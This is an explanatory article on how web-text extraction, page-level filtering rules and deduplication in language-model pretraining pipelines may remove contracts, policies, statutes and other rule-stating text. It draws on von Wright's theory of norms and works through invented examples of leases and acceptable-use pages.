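# How pretraining data filters affect what language models learn about rules and obligations

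## What rule-stating text is and how a pretraining corpus is made

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, the model learns from a collection of text called the pretraining corpus. The corpus contains trillions of words, many of them from public web pages. Before training, developers strip menus and footers from these pages, delete duplicates, and discard pages that score badly on some measure of quality.

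Privacy policies, contracts, terms of service and licences create duties, often in repetitive prose. For example, a company that promises in its privacy policy to delete a customer's records within thirty days of a request has taken on a duty that the customer can hold it to. A cleaning program may treat such a policy as clutter because it is linked from the foot of a page and much of its wording recurs on thousands of other sites. If cleaning removes this kind of text more often than other text, models will be trained on fewer examples of people creating obligations. They may also understand obligations less well as a result, but that would need separate evidence.

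### Laying down rules and writing about them

Rule-stating text itself lays down what someone must, may or must not do. Examples include leases, statutes, school attendance policies and software licences. Text that reports, explains or debates rules without laying any down is text about rules. Moral arguments and practical instructions also use the language of obligation. Four invented sentences about renting a home, each containing "must", show how similar these kinds of writing can be.

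| Where it appears | Sentence | What the writer is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | "The tenant must give two months' notice before leaving." | Imposing a duty |
| News report on evictions | "The tenants must leave by Friday under an order the court made last week." | Reporting a duty that a court imposed |
| Essay on fairness to tenants | "A landlord must never put a family on the street over one late payment." | Arguing for a moral principle |
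| Guide to moving house | "To get your whole deposit back, you must clean the oven." | Advising on means to an end |

Only the lease is rule-stating, and most of the distinctions needed to explain why are in the philosopher G. H. von Wright's book *Norm and Action* (1963). In the opening chapter, *On Norms In General*, he calls laws, commands and permissions "prescriptions", which somebody in authority issues to somebody else, makes known and backs with a sanction. A lease fits this description with one adjustment, because a landlord does not command a tenant. Both sides sign the lease, and von Wright treated a contract as a kind of promise. In a later chapter, *Norms Language and Truth*, he compared giving an order with making a promise, because in both cases uttering the words helps create the duty. The definition above uses "lays down" in this sense, so it covers a privacy policy, which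 largely binds the company that issues it, as well as a statute that a legislature passes to bind other people.

The moving guide's advice to clean the oven to get the deposit back is what von Wright called a technical norm, a direction for reaching some end. His example is heating a hut to make it habitable. A tenant who does not care about the deposit breaks no rule by leaving the oven dirty, and neither does a cook who departs from a recipe or a user who ignores a software manual. The word "if" does not distinguish such directions from real rules, because real rules can have conditions too. Von Wright's "If the dog barks, don't run" is an order that applies when a dog barks, just as a late-fee clause applies when the rent is late.

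The essay is harder to classify. No particular person issues a moral principle, unless God does, and von Wright doubted that morality can be reduced to either orders or advice about how to achieve a goal. For sorting documents, it is enough to know that the essayist has no power to change what landlords owe tenants.

A report that a rule exists is the hardest kind of text to tell apart from a statement of the rule itself, because the wording can be identical. Von Wright gives the example "You may park your car in front of my house." If the speaker is granting permission, the sentence is neither true nor false. If the speaker is reporting what the parking regulations already allow, it is true or false depending on whether such a regulation exists. Von Wright concluded that nobody can tell from the words alone whether a sentence states a norm, because that depends on how the writer is using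 it. Legal codes add to the difficulty because they often word requirements as plain statements of fact. In his example, the Finnish constitution required the president to take office on 1 March after the election, but the text said only that the president "assumes office on 1 March."

Counting rule-stating text in a corpus therefore requires looking beyond single sentences to who wrote the page, for whom and with what authority. A single document can also mix rules with other text. A software manual may end with a licence, and a newspaper may print a clause of a statute in full. The printed clause is then part of a report, but a model trained on the article is still trained on the clause's wording. Text about rules can therefore preserve some of the wording of rules whose own documents a filter has removed.

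Communities pass on customs mostly by imitation and do not need to write them down, so a text-only model learns them from descriptions and stories. Prescriptions, by contrast, cannot exist without language, and the written ones appear in their own documents, which a filter can remove.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Philosophers and linguists use the word "deontic", from the Greek for duty, for whatever concerns obligation, permission and prohibition. These notions define one another. Write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ for "not". The traditional scheme, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it, then runs:

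- p is forbidden when O(¬p), that is, when it is obligatory that not p;
- p is permitted when ¬O(¬p), that is, when p is not forbidden;
- p is optional when neither O(p) nor O(¬p) holds.

A lease that bans dogs obliges the tenant not to keep one. If the lease neither requires nor bans keeping a dog, keeping one is optional. Every act is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. "Permitted" covers both obligatory and optional acts, since a tenant who must pay the rent is also allowed to pay it.

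*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) gives everyday examples of such inferences. "You are not permitted to litter" means the same as "It is mandatory not to litter." But "You are not required to use the internet" does not imply "You are not allowed to use the internet", although the sentences differ by only one word. Someone who made that mistake when reading a contract would treat an optional act as a breach.

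The scheme is tidy partly because it assumes that obligations never conflict. People do make promises that they cannot keep together, and in the standard logic two contradictory obligations absurdly make everything obligatory. Logicians have built several rival systems to avoid this. More basically, people can violate obligations. Nobody can infer that a tenant pays on the first of the month from the statement "the tenant must pay on the first of the month", or that tenants are allowed to pay late from the fact that most of them do. A corpus can therefore contain many descriptions of what people do without establishing what the rules require of them.

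Many rules concern what happens after a violation, and these are surprisingly hard to analyse. In *Modality and Language* (2006), the linguist Kai von Fintel imagines a city that bans double parking and fines anyone who does it. Robin has double-parked, so Robin must pay a fine. If "must" meant "true in every situation in which everybody obeys the bylaws", then "Robin must pay a fine" would be false, because nobody double-parks or pays the fine in those situations. The semanticist Angelika Kratzer's solution, which von Fintel sets out, starts from the actual circumstances, including Robin's offence, and uses the bylaws to rank the ways events could go on from there. Robin must pay because Robin pays in all the best-ranked continuations. Late fees and termination clauses have the same structure.

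The words themselves show little of this logic. *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!* (von Fintel and Gillies, 2010) begins with the example "It must be raining", which draws a conclusion from evidence and imposes no duty. "He may not have any cake" refuses permission, while "He may not be home" expresses a doubt. "Shall" can be a simple future, as in "we shall see". The engineers who write internet standards tried to fix the problem with a convention. In documents that adopt it, MUST, SHALL and MAY have special defined meanings only when they appear in capitals. Even so, *RFC 2119 Clarification* (Leiba, 2017) warned that a lot of normative text does not use the special words. A keyword search will therefore match sentences like "It must be raining" and miss rules stated without the keywords, including parts of constitutions.

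### From web crawl to corpus

The cleaning programs know nothing of these distinctions. They work on layout, repetition, word statistics and learned scores, usually in the following order.

1. A crawler downloads web pages. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that held around 250 billion pages in late 2023, according to Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*.
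2. A text extractor pulls the main text out of each page's code and tries to leave behind boilerplate, meaning text that recurs across pages, such as menus, footers and standard notices.
3. Line and page rules drop material that is too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or from a blocked address. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, list among the rules behind C4, an early and still common corpus, one that deleted lines with terms-of-use or cookie-policy statements.
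4. Deduplication removes documents or passages that repeat others, exactly or nearly.
5. A quality classifier, which is a small model, scores each document, and developers keep the high scorers.
6. Developers mix the surviving web text with other collections and decide how much of each the model will read. The main pretraining mix in *Olmo 3* (2025) came to 5.9 trillion tokens and put web pages beside academic PDFs and code. (A token is the unit a model reads, a word or part of one.)

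*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model developer's account of its own data, describes much the same sequence for crawls up to October 2025. The last filter in that sequence rates web pages on several scales, including information density and "web noise". Other teams order the middle stages differently. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact copies before it blocks unwanted web addresses, and Penedo and colleagues applied one set of page rules before deduplication and further sets after it.

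These stages discard most of the text that enters them. Exact deduplication cut CuraWeb from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and the address blocklist then cut it to 39.1 billion. Penedo and colleagues had about 36 trillion tokens after text extraction and their first filtering rules, 20 trillion after deduplication, and 15 trillion in the finished FineWeb corpus. A classifier for educational value then selected 1.3 trillion of those tokens for the FineWeb-Edu subset, under 4% of the 36 trillion.

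Totals like these do not show which kinds of text were removed. Working that out requires a retention rate for each kind, which is the share of it that survives a filter. Suppose, with invented figures, that rule-stating text makes up 2% of a crawl and that a filter keeps 10% of it but 20% of everything else. Rule-stating text then falls to about 1% of the corpus. Each filtering stage multiplies the ratio of rule-stating text to other text by the ratio of their retention rates, so small biases compound. Four stages that each keep rule-stating text at 80% of the rate for other text would cut the ratio of rule-stating text to other text to about 41% of its starting value.

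### Why the mix matters

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. During pretraining, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log q at each position in the training text, where q is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It then adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. After the words "The tenant shall not", a model trained on many leases will give substantial probability to "sublet" or "assign", while a model trained mainly on news has had fewer relevant examples to learn from.

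The penalty is an average over the whole corpus, so a kind of text that makes up 1% of the tokens contributes 1% of the terms in that average, and training puts little direct pressure on the model to predict it well. In general, Albalak and colleagues expect a model to do well on new text when its training data contains a lot of similar text. Penedo and colleagues saw the effect of selection when they trained models that differed only in their data. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, against 46% for the one trained on ordinary FineWeb, though models trained on ordinary FineWeb were generally better at predicting broad web text.

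What developers notice about a filter also depends on the tests they use. Penedo and colleagues chose among filters by scores on eight benchmarks of common sense, reasoning and academic knowledge, none of which focuses on reading contracts or policies. A filter could remove a lot of rule-stating text without changing those scores.

That leaves two claims to test, one about corpora and one about models. The first is that the usual filters keep a smaller share of rule-stating text than of other text, so corpora under-represent it. Researchers can check this by counting, at least where the pipeline is public, but Penedo and colleagues note that companies often guard their methods as trade secrets. The direct evidence concerns how quality classifiers treat legal notices, a category of web page that covers terms of service, disclaimers, privacy policies and licence agreements. FineWeb-Edu provides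 weaker, less direct evidence. Its classifier reduced a cluster of pages on business, finance and law, but that cluster is grouped by topic, so it can include columns about court cases as well as contracts.

The claim about models is that this loss weakens what they learn about norms. Testing it requires comparing models trained with and without the missing text, and the evidence so far is indirect. The claim could be false even if the claim about corpora is true. Models may learn enough about obligations from court reports and textbooks, or developers may restore statutes and contracts when they mix in other collections. Even a small share of a very large corpus is a lot of text. For example, 0.1% of FineWeb would be 15 billion tokens, though many of them might repeat the same standard clauses.

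## Text extraction, boilerplate removal and page-level rules

Text extraction and page-level rules run before any classifier scores a document, so later filters cannot recover any rule-stating text deleted at this stage. Developers of open pipelines publish their page-level rules, so it is fairly easy to predict which contracts, statutes and policies will lose text. It is much harder to find out how much is lost, because developers count tokens and pages but rarely count documents by type.

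### How extraction tools find the main text

A crawled page arrives as HTML code, in which tags mark headings, paragraphs, lists, menus and other blocks. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared the extraction tools used to build three large open corpora: jusText for Nemotron-CC, Trafilatura for FineWeb, and Resiliparse for DCLM-Baseline.

jusText cuts a page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, its link density and its share of stopwords. Link density is the proportion of a block's text that sits inside links. Stopwords are very common words such as "the", "of" and "or". A menu is short, consists almost entirely of links and has few stopwords, so jusText drops it. A paragraph from an essay passes easily.

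Most legal prose should pass too. In "The tenant shall not assign or sublet the whole or any part of the premises", 8 of the 15 words (53%) are stopwords. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html extractors.trafilatura*, a reference page for its NeMo Curator toolkit, gives 30–40% as the usual share in English text, and the toolkit lets developers set a minimum share for keeping a paragraph. A terse house rule like "Quiet hours 10pm to 7am" has one stopword in five words and would fail a minimum in or near that range.

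Trafilatura relies more on page structure. Its source code deletes sections that match a list of unwanted elements, then deletes blocks, lists and paragraphs with too high a link density in two passes. According to Trafilatura's *Settings and customization*, the tool also removes "aside" elements and their contents by default. Web designers use these elements for side notes. If fewer than 250 characters remain, the tool tries fallback methods, which can include jusText. The same guide suggests changing the element lists "for documents which are not news articles", so the defaults evidently suit news best.

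Resiliparse applies simple rules to tags and text patterns, and its developers built it for speed.

All three tools aim to leave out footers. Trafilatura's project description lists headers, footers and boilerplate as recurring noise. docs.rs' *CompiledXpaths*, the documentation for a port of Trafilatura to another programming language, summarises the unwanted elements as "navigation, footers, ads, etc." *WCXB* (Foley, 2026), a benchmark of 13 extraction tools, adds cookie banners to the text that a good tool discards. None of these descriptions names terms of service, licences or other legal text as a target, which suggests that legal text is at risk because of where it appears on a page, whatever its subject.

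### A notice in a footer and a policy on its own page

A website's footer might read: "© Example Ltd. You may not copy any part of this site without our written permission. Terms of use. Privacy policy." The second sentence is a prohibition, and a tool that deletes the footer removes that prohibition from every page of the site. This loss matters little if the same words also appear on the linked terms of use page.

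A stand-alone policy is the main text of its page and is usually laid out like an article, with headings and paragraphs in a single block. Extraction tools handle articles well. Foley scored each tool on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a tool finds more of the main text and adds less of anything else. Trafilatura scored 0.92 on articles but only 0.58 on forum threads. Extraction therefore probably deletes footer notices and keeps most stand-alone policies.

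Nobody has measured this directly, so it is an inference from layout. Foley's 2,008 test pages fall into seven types: articles, forums, products, collections, listings, documentation and service pages. There is no type for policies, contracts or statutes.

Some pages that state rules have features that extraction tools can handle badly. Li and colleagues found that jusText generally removes tables, so a contract that lists its fees in a table would lose those fees. Online statutes often link every cross-reference. If both references in "Subject to section 14 and section 19." are linked, link text makes up 20 of the 37 characters. A link-density test could misclassify a run of such provisions as a menu.

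The number of footer notices that survive depends heavily on the extraction tool. Foley's annotation included short phrases from each page's boilerplate, which a correct extraction should leave out. Resiliparse kept 22.8% of these phrases and Trafilatura kept 6.6%. A corpus extracted with Resiliparse should therefore start with more footer notices than one extracted with Trafilatura, although Foley did not separate legal phrases from menus and advertisements.

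The choice of tool also affects which pages survive, because later rules act on the text the tool produces. Li and colleagues ran the same filters and deduplication on the output of all three tools. Only 39% of the pages that survived did so under more than one tool. For 7.6% of the domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single tool accounted for at least 80% of those pages. A company's terms of service could end up in one corpus but not another because of how the company laid out its site.

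These differences barely affect scores on general benchmarks. *Blu-WERP* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) trained models on text from each tool, and their average scores fell between 44.0% and 44.7%, compared with 40.6% for the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. Li and colleagues also found that no tool was consistently best on standard tests. But when they trained models partly on pages with tables and tested them on questions about tables, the model trained on Resiliparse's output scored 11.9%, against 3.7% for Trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText. Extraction can therefore weaken a particular skill without much effect on general scores, but no comparable experiment exists for rules.

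Newer tools use a small language model to choose the main text. In *AICC* (2025), one such tool, MinerU-HTML, scored 0.818 on a main-text extraction benchmark, compared with 0.636 for Trafilatura. Foley's benchmark shows a smaller gap, 0.827 against 0.791, and almost none on articles. *Dripper* (2025), which covers the same tool, reports that a model trained on MinerU-HTML's output averaged 50.8% across 13 benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on Trafilatura's. If policy pages are like articles in this respect, switching to a model-based tool would change little for them. It would matter more for rules on forums, such as a moderator's pinned post, because the older tools do badly there.

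### The C4 rules, applied to a page of prohibitions

Many of today's page rules go back to C4, the corpus that Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built to train a model called T5. They started from Common Crawl's own plain text for April 2019, which still contained a lot of menus and notices, and cleaned it with rules written by hand. The main ones were:

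- Keep a line only if it ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or end quotation mark.
- Keep a line only if it has at least five words.
- Delete any line that contains "terms of use", "privacy policy" or "cookie policy", or one of three set phrases about using cookies.
- Delete any line that contains the word "Javascript".
- Discard any page with fewer than three sentences.
- Discard any page that contains a curly bracket, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a word from a published list of obscenities.

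They also removed repeated three-sentence spans, a form of deduplication.

Raffel and colleagues added the rule on policy phrases because many pages carried boilerplate policy notices. The other rules targeted different text, such as error messages and stray computer code. A short invented page on which a company sets out acceptable use of its service illustrates the combined effect of all the rules.

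| Line on the page | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use | Fails | No end mark, and only two words |
| You must not: | Fails | Ends in a colon, and has only three words |
| (a) share your password; | Fails | Ends in a semicolon, and has only four words even with the label |
| (b) resell the service; or | Fails | Ends in "or" |
| (c) remove notices required by our terms of use. | Fails | Contains "terms of use" |
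| We may suspend accounts that break these rules. | Passes | Eight words and a full stop |

Filtering removes all three prohibitions and leaves only the line that gives the company a permission. A page with one sentence has too few to keep, so filtering then removes the whole page.

If the company had added two more sentences about its right to change prices, the page would have had three sentences, enough for the filter to keep it. The page would then include the company's warning that it may suspend accounts for breaking "these rules", but none of the rules themselves.

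The outcome depends much more on format than on content. Suppose the company had written the same prohibitions as separate sentences, each on its own line: "You must not share your password." "You must not resell the service." "You must not remove notices required by our terms of use." The first two would pass the filter, and with the sentence on suspending accounts, the page would have the three sentences it needs to be kept. If an extraction tool had instead joined the original list into one line, that line would end in a full stop but contain "terms of use", so the filter would remove all three prohibitions.

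The list of policy phrases includes "terms of use" but oddly omits "terms of service", "terms and conditions" and "licence agreement", so the filter can treat two equivalent documents differently because of their titles. Within a privacy policy, the rule removes lines that name the policy. It removes "By using this site you accept our privacy policy" but keeps "We will delete your records within thirty days of a request". A policy written in full paragraphs may therefore keep many of its duties but lose the lines that explain whom it binds. It loses more text if every paragraph names the policy, because a line of web text is often a whole paragraph.

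The same phrases also appear in text about rules. For example, the filtering rule would delete the key line of a news story if it read "The regulator found that the app's privacy policy misled its users." Because the filtering rule deletes some journalism, its deletions are a poor guide to how much rule-stating text is lost relative to other text.

Rules that discard whole pages can also remove legal documents by accident. Contract templates sometimes mark blanks with curly brackets, as in "{name of tenant}", and one such blank is enough to get the page discarded. A code of conduct that spells out the slurs it bans could be discarded because those words are on the list of obscenities.

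These effects all follow from the wording of the rules. Raffel and colleagues did not count how many policies or contracts C4 lost.

### What later pipelines did with the policy rule

In the FineWeb paper, Penedo and colleagues made a rare measurement of how much text each of C4's rules removes. They applied the rules to a 2019 crawl that they had already filtered and deduplicated. The policy rule removed under 0.5% of tokens. They judged this too little to justify training a model to test the rule alone, so their experiments don't show whether it helps or harms a model.

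FineWeb adopted C4's rules on policy lines, Javascript lines, "lorem ipsum", curly brackets and text that is too short, which together deleted about 7% of all tokens. It left out C4's requirement that every line end in a punctuation mark, because that rule alone deleted about 30%, which the team considered excessive.

Leaving out the punctuation rule matters a good deal for lists of duties and bans. Under FineWeb's version of the C4 rules, items (a) and (b) on the acceptable-use page would no longer fail for ending in a semicolon or in "or". But of all the C4 rules tested individually, the punctuation rule gave the biggest improvement on HellaSwag, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday description. A developer who went by that score alone, and could accept losing the tokens, would have kept the rule that does the most damage to lists of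 prohibitions.

The figure of under 0.5% comes from text that Penedo and colleagues had already run through Trafilatura, which strips out most footers and banners, so the policy rule had less to find there than in the raw text behind C4. The figure also doesn't show how much rule-stating text was lost, because a small share of a corpus can be a large share of one kind of text. Suppose, for illustration, that rule-stating text made up 2% of the tokens. The rule could remove up to a quarter of it if every deleted token came from it, but very little if the deleted lines were mostly leftover cookie banners and news stories.

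NVIDIA's NeMo Curator toolkit includes a harsher filter than C4's phrase rule. According to the reference page for its hand-written filters, *nemo_curator.stages.text.filters.heuristic.string*, it discards a whole document when more than 40% of the paragraphs contain phrases such as "terms of use" or "privacy policy". For example, if a privacy policy has twelve paragraphs, each on one line, and five contain the phrase "privacy policy", C4's rule would delete those five and keep the other seven. NVIDIA's filter would discard the whole document, because five out of twelve is 42%. If only four paragraphs (33%) contained the phrase, the document would stay below the limit.

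The filter also has a setting called "remove_if_at_top_or_bottom", which is on by default. NVIDIA does not explain it further, but its name suggests that a page could fail because its first paragraph is the title "Privacy policy", whatever the other paragraphs contain. A milder tool in the same toolkit, documented in NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.text.modifiers.string.c4*, discards individual sentences that contain the phrases. Developers can choose either tool, so the harsher filter's existence does not show that any particular model's corpus went through it.

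A filter based on the share of matching paragraphs targets whole policies more closely than C4's line rule does. A news story may mention a privacy policy in one or two of its twenty paragraphs and still pass, while a policy that keeps referring to itself is much more likely to exceed the 40% threshold. This is good design if the aim is to remove notices, but it concentrates the loss on them. NVIDIA gives the threshold without reporting how many documents of each kind exceed it.

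### Repetition, bullets and short lines

Other widely used rules make no mention of legal text at all. Many come from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. FineWeb applied Gopher's quality and repetition rules with their original thresholds, and NVIDIA documents many of the same rules. Penedo and colleagues then added three of their own. These discard a document when:

- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation;
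- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines (Gopher's limit was 20%);
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

The table below applies the main rules to three typical documents: a contract in numbered paragraphs, a statute with lettered items that end in semicolons, and house rules in a bulleted list of short phrases. The entries are inferred from the wording of the main rules, since neither NVIDIA nor Penedo and colleagues published results for such documents.

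| Discard the document if... | Contract | Statute | House rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| it has under 50 or over 100,000 words (Gopher) | Passes | Fails if a very long act is on one page | Fails if the list is short |
| over 90% of lines start with a bullet (Gopher) | Passes | Passes, because "(a)" is not a bullet mark | Fails with ten or more bullets under one heading |
| repeated phrases make up too much of it (Gopher) | Usually passes | Usually passes | At risk if every line opens the same way |
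| at most 12% of lines end in punctuation (FineWeb) | Passes | Fails if it is mostly long lists | Fails if the phrases have no full stops |
| at least 10% of characters are in duplicated lines (FineWeb) | Usually passes | Usually passes | Usually passes |
| at least 67% of lines are under 30 characters (FineWeb) | Passes | Usually passes | Fails |

Whether the statute passes the punctuation rule depends on the length of its lists. If only full stops and other sentence-ending marks count, an eight-line provision whose only full stop is at the end has 12.5% of its lines ending in punctuation and passes. A nine-line provision of the same kind has 11.1% and fails. A whole act contains many provisions, so its result depends on the average, but legal websites often give each section its own page. On those sites, a definitions section or a long list of offences is the most likely to fail.

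Repetition is harder to avoid in rules than in most writing, because drafters repeat a phrase to keep its meaning fixed. One of Gopher's measures finds the most frequent short phrase and calculates its share of the text. In a list of four house rules, "Guests must not smoke indoors," "Guests must not light candles," "Guests must not feed the cat" and "Guests must not move the beds," the phrase "Guests must not" accounts for 52 of the 97 letters, or 54%. A long contract may use "the tenant must" dozens of times, but the phrase will cover only a small part of the text. Developers also implement repetition filters differently. Some count every occurrence of a repeated phrase and others leave out the first, so two pipelines described as using the same filter can give quite different scores to a document that contains the same passage twice.

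Rules against duplicated lines are less likely to remove contracts. A contract might repeat "Name:", "Signature:" and "Date:" for each party, but these lines make up little of the text unless the contract is very short. Blank forms are more likely to be removed, as are pages that print the same notice under every item.

One filtering rule can make a page fail another that it would otherwise pass. On the invented acceptable-use page, four of the six lines have fewer than 30 characters. That is 66.7%, just under FineWeb's limit of 67%. But the policy rule runs earlier and deletes item (c), one of the two long lines, so four of the remaining five lines (80%) are short and the page fails. With only 31 words, the page would already have failed Gopher's minimum of 50, but a page with two lists of the same shape would meet that minimum and then fail FineWeb's limit in the same way.

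NVIDIA's toolkit has further limits that could affect particular kinds of rule. One discards a document if digits make up more than 15% of its characters. In the parking tariff "Zone 2: £14.50 per 24 hours", 7 of the 27 characters are digits, or 26%. Another discards a document if more than 10% of its text is in parentheses. Labels like "(a)" rarely make up that much of a document, but they could in a list of very short items.

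The way Penedo and colleagues chose their thresholds helps explain why lists of rules get filtered out. They took two versions of one 2013 crawl that differed in how duplicates had been removed, and treated the better one as high quality and the other as low quality. The worse version contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted text. They calculated over 50 statistics for both, looked for values that were much more common in the worse version, and trained models to test 16 candidate filters. The three filters they kept together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. Nothing in this process distinguished a list of advertising keywords from a list of prohibitions, since both have short lines and few full stops.

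### Rules in prose and rules in lists

These filters lower the share of rule-stating text only if they remove a larger fraction of it than of other text. Product listings, recipes, timetables and forum threads also have short lines and missing full stops. C4's punctuation rule deleted about 30% of the tokens in Penedo and colleagues' test crawl, too many to have come from legal text alone. A contract in full paragraphs probably keeps more of its text than an average web page does, so its share of the corpus could rise.

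A bulleted list of prohibitions is much more likely to be removed. Overall, the format filters most likely shift the mix of rule-stating text away from lists and towards prose. Clubs, landlords, schools and forum moderators would lose more of their rules than companies and legislatures, which publish long documents, because these smaller sources often post only a dozen short lines. The filters could also remove more duties than permissions, since drafters often put bans and conditions in lists and general powers in full sentences, as the acceptable-use page does, although nobody has counted how common that pattern is on the web.

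Unlike the other rules, those on policy phrases pick out legal notices by their vocabulary, whether the text is prose or a list. This makes them the clearest case of selective deletion at this stage. The only published estimate of their effect is FineWeb's, which is at most 0.5% of tokens and doesn't separate policies from cookie banners or journalism.

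## Deduplication and standard clauses

A contract written in full paragraphs passes most page-level rules, but much of its wording also appears in other contracts, and deduplication removes text just for being repeated. Most people who write a lease or a privacy policy start from a template, keep the clauses that lawyers have already checked, and fill in names, dates, amounts and exceptions. Public offices do the same. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) grouped official documents by similarity and found boilerplate at the centre of the vast majority of groups, probably because offices share templates and the law prescribes some of the phrasing.

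The parts that people fill in create the particular obligations. Two leases from one template may differ in only twenty words, but those words set the rent, the notice period and whether the tenant may keep a dog. Small differences also matter between software licences. *Detecting and Fixing Violations of Modification Terms in Open Source Licenses* (2023) quotes what several licences require of programmers who modify a file. Apache-2.0 requires a prominent notice that they changed it, while GPL-3.0 also requires a date, so an undated notice that satisfies Apache-2.0 would breach GPL-3.0.

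Deduplication programs compare how much text two documents share. They give the word "not" no more weight than any other word.

### Removing repeated passages

The simplest method removes documents that match character for character. It keeps most filled-in contracts, because a single changed name makes two documents different. For C4, Raffel and colleagues used a finer method, keeping only one copy of any three-sentence span that occurred more than once in the corpus.

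A web page might contain a lease of seven sentences. The first three and the last three are standard and impose duties about rent, repairs and subletting. The fourth, "The tenant may keep one cat called Miso", appears nowhere else. Unless this lease is the copy the program keeps, the program deletes the first three sentences and the last three, because each of these spans also appears in other leases. It keeps the fourth sentence because every span that includes it is unique.

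After deduplication, the corpus holds one complete set of standard clauses and many fragments like this lease, which permits a cat but omits the rent terms. If the lease had also exempted the garden from clause 6, a model could train on the exception without its rule.

The result depends heavily on where the changes fall. If the drafter had altered every third sentence, no three-sentence span would match and the whole lease would survive. A repeated sentence can also survive if its neighbours vary. This may explain why one 61-word sentence appears more than 60,000 times in C4, as Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) report in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*.

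Penedo and colleagues tried a similar method on FineWeb, removing repeated spans of three lines across all crawls. Their version treated every number as zero when matching lines. "The rent is £900" and "The rent is £850" would therefore count as the same line, so clauses that differed only in the amount could be deleted as duplicates. The method removed 80.9% of the tokens, and models trained on the rest scored worse, so FineWeb does not use it.

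### Matching near-copies

Many pipelines, including FineWeb's, use a technique called MinHash to find documents that are almost the same. It relies on hash functions, which are fixed procedures for turning a piece of text into a number that looks random.

1. Split each document into overlapping sequences of five words. "The tenant may keep a dog" gives "The tenant may keep a" and "tenant may keep a dog".
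2. Apply one hash function to every sequence in the document and record the smallest result. Repeat with 111 other hash functions, so that 112 numbers represent the document.
3. Divide the 112 numbers into 14 groups of 8.
4. Treat two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one group.

The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences that appear in either. Each distinct sequence across both documents is equally likely to produce the smallest hash. The two documents have the same smallest hash if they share the sequence that produces it, which has probability s.

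All 8 numbers in a group therefore agree with probability s^8, and a group fails to match with probability 1 − s^8. All 14 groups fail with probability (1 − s^8)^14. The probability that the program matches the two documents is what remains:

1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The table compares FineWeb's settings with those of RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus that used 450 groups of 20. The second column of percentages comes from putting RefinedWeb's numbers into the same formula.

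| Similarity s | Chance of a match, FineWeb | Chance of a match, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | over 99% |
| 0.85 | 99% | nearly 100% |

RefinedWeb's cut-off is sharper but needs 9,000 hashes per document. Penedo and colleagues accepted more uncertainty near the threshold to save computing time and storage.

A 1,004-word lease template contains 1,000 five-word sequences if none repeats, and changing one word alters the five sequences that include it. If two leases based on the template differ in twenty scattered words, they share 900 of the 1,100 sequences found in either, so s is 0.82 and FineWeb's program matches them 96% of the time. With forty different words, s falls to 0.67 and the chance of a match to 43%. If the leases differ only by an extra "not", s is 0.99 and a match is virtually certain, even if one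 lease allows dogs and the other bans them.

Short documents need fewer changes to avoid removal as duplicates. On a page of 54 words, changing two words lowers the similarity as much as changing forty does in the lease. A club's adapted version of a short list of rules may therefore stay in the data, if it passes the page-level filters that penalize short lines. Those filters are less likely to remove a long contract, but deduplication is more likely to remove it.

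Other settings would treat the same leases differently. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, counts two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. Each changed word alters twenty sequences, so in a contract with 1,000 sequences, five scattered changes reduce the shared part to 90%, which is just enough to avoid a match. The two leases that differ in twenty words would share only 60%, so both would stay.

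### How a family of templates shrinks to one document

After FineWeb's program matches pairs of documents, it joins the pairs into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C do not match. The program then keeps one document at random from each cluster and deletes the rest.

Contracts are prone to this kind of chain because people adapt them from earlier contracts. Suppose five landlords each copy the previous landlord's lease and change twenty words that the others left alone. Each neighbouring pair has a 96% chance of matching. The first and last leases differ in eighty words, so their similarity is only 0.43 and they have a less than 2% chance of matching directly. But they will usually end up in the same cluster because the intermediate versions link them.

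Thousands of documents can be based on one popular template, and the one that deduplication keeps could be a blank form or a lease with unusual terms. Either way, the corpus loses the evidence of how terms vary from one agreement to another.

### Deduplicating all snapshots together or one at a time

Common Crawl releases its archive as a series of snapshots, and a page that stays online can appear in many of them. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated their 96 snapshots together. They worked backwards from the newest, removing from each older snapshot whatever matched a newer one. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left a corpus of 4 trillion tokens. Yet a model trained on a sample of this corpus performed little better than one trained without deduplication.

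To find the reason, they examined one snapshot from 2013. They trained one model on text from the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication, and another on the removed text, which came to 171 billion tokens after they deduplicated it separately. The second model did better. They later used the surviving text as the low-quality sample for choosing their page-level filters. Pages that people maintain for years probably match newer copies of themselves, which would leave the old snapshots with proportionally more abandoned pages and spam.

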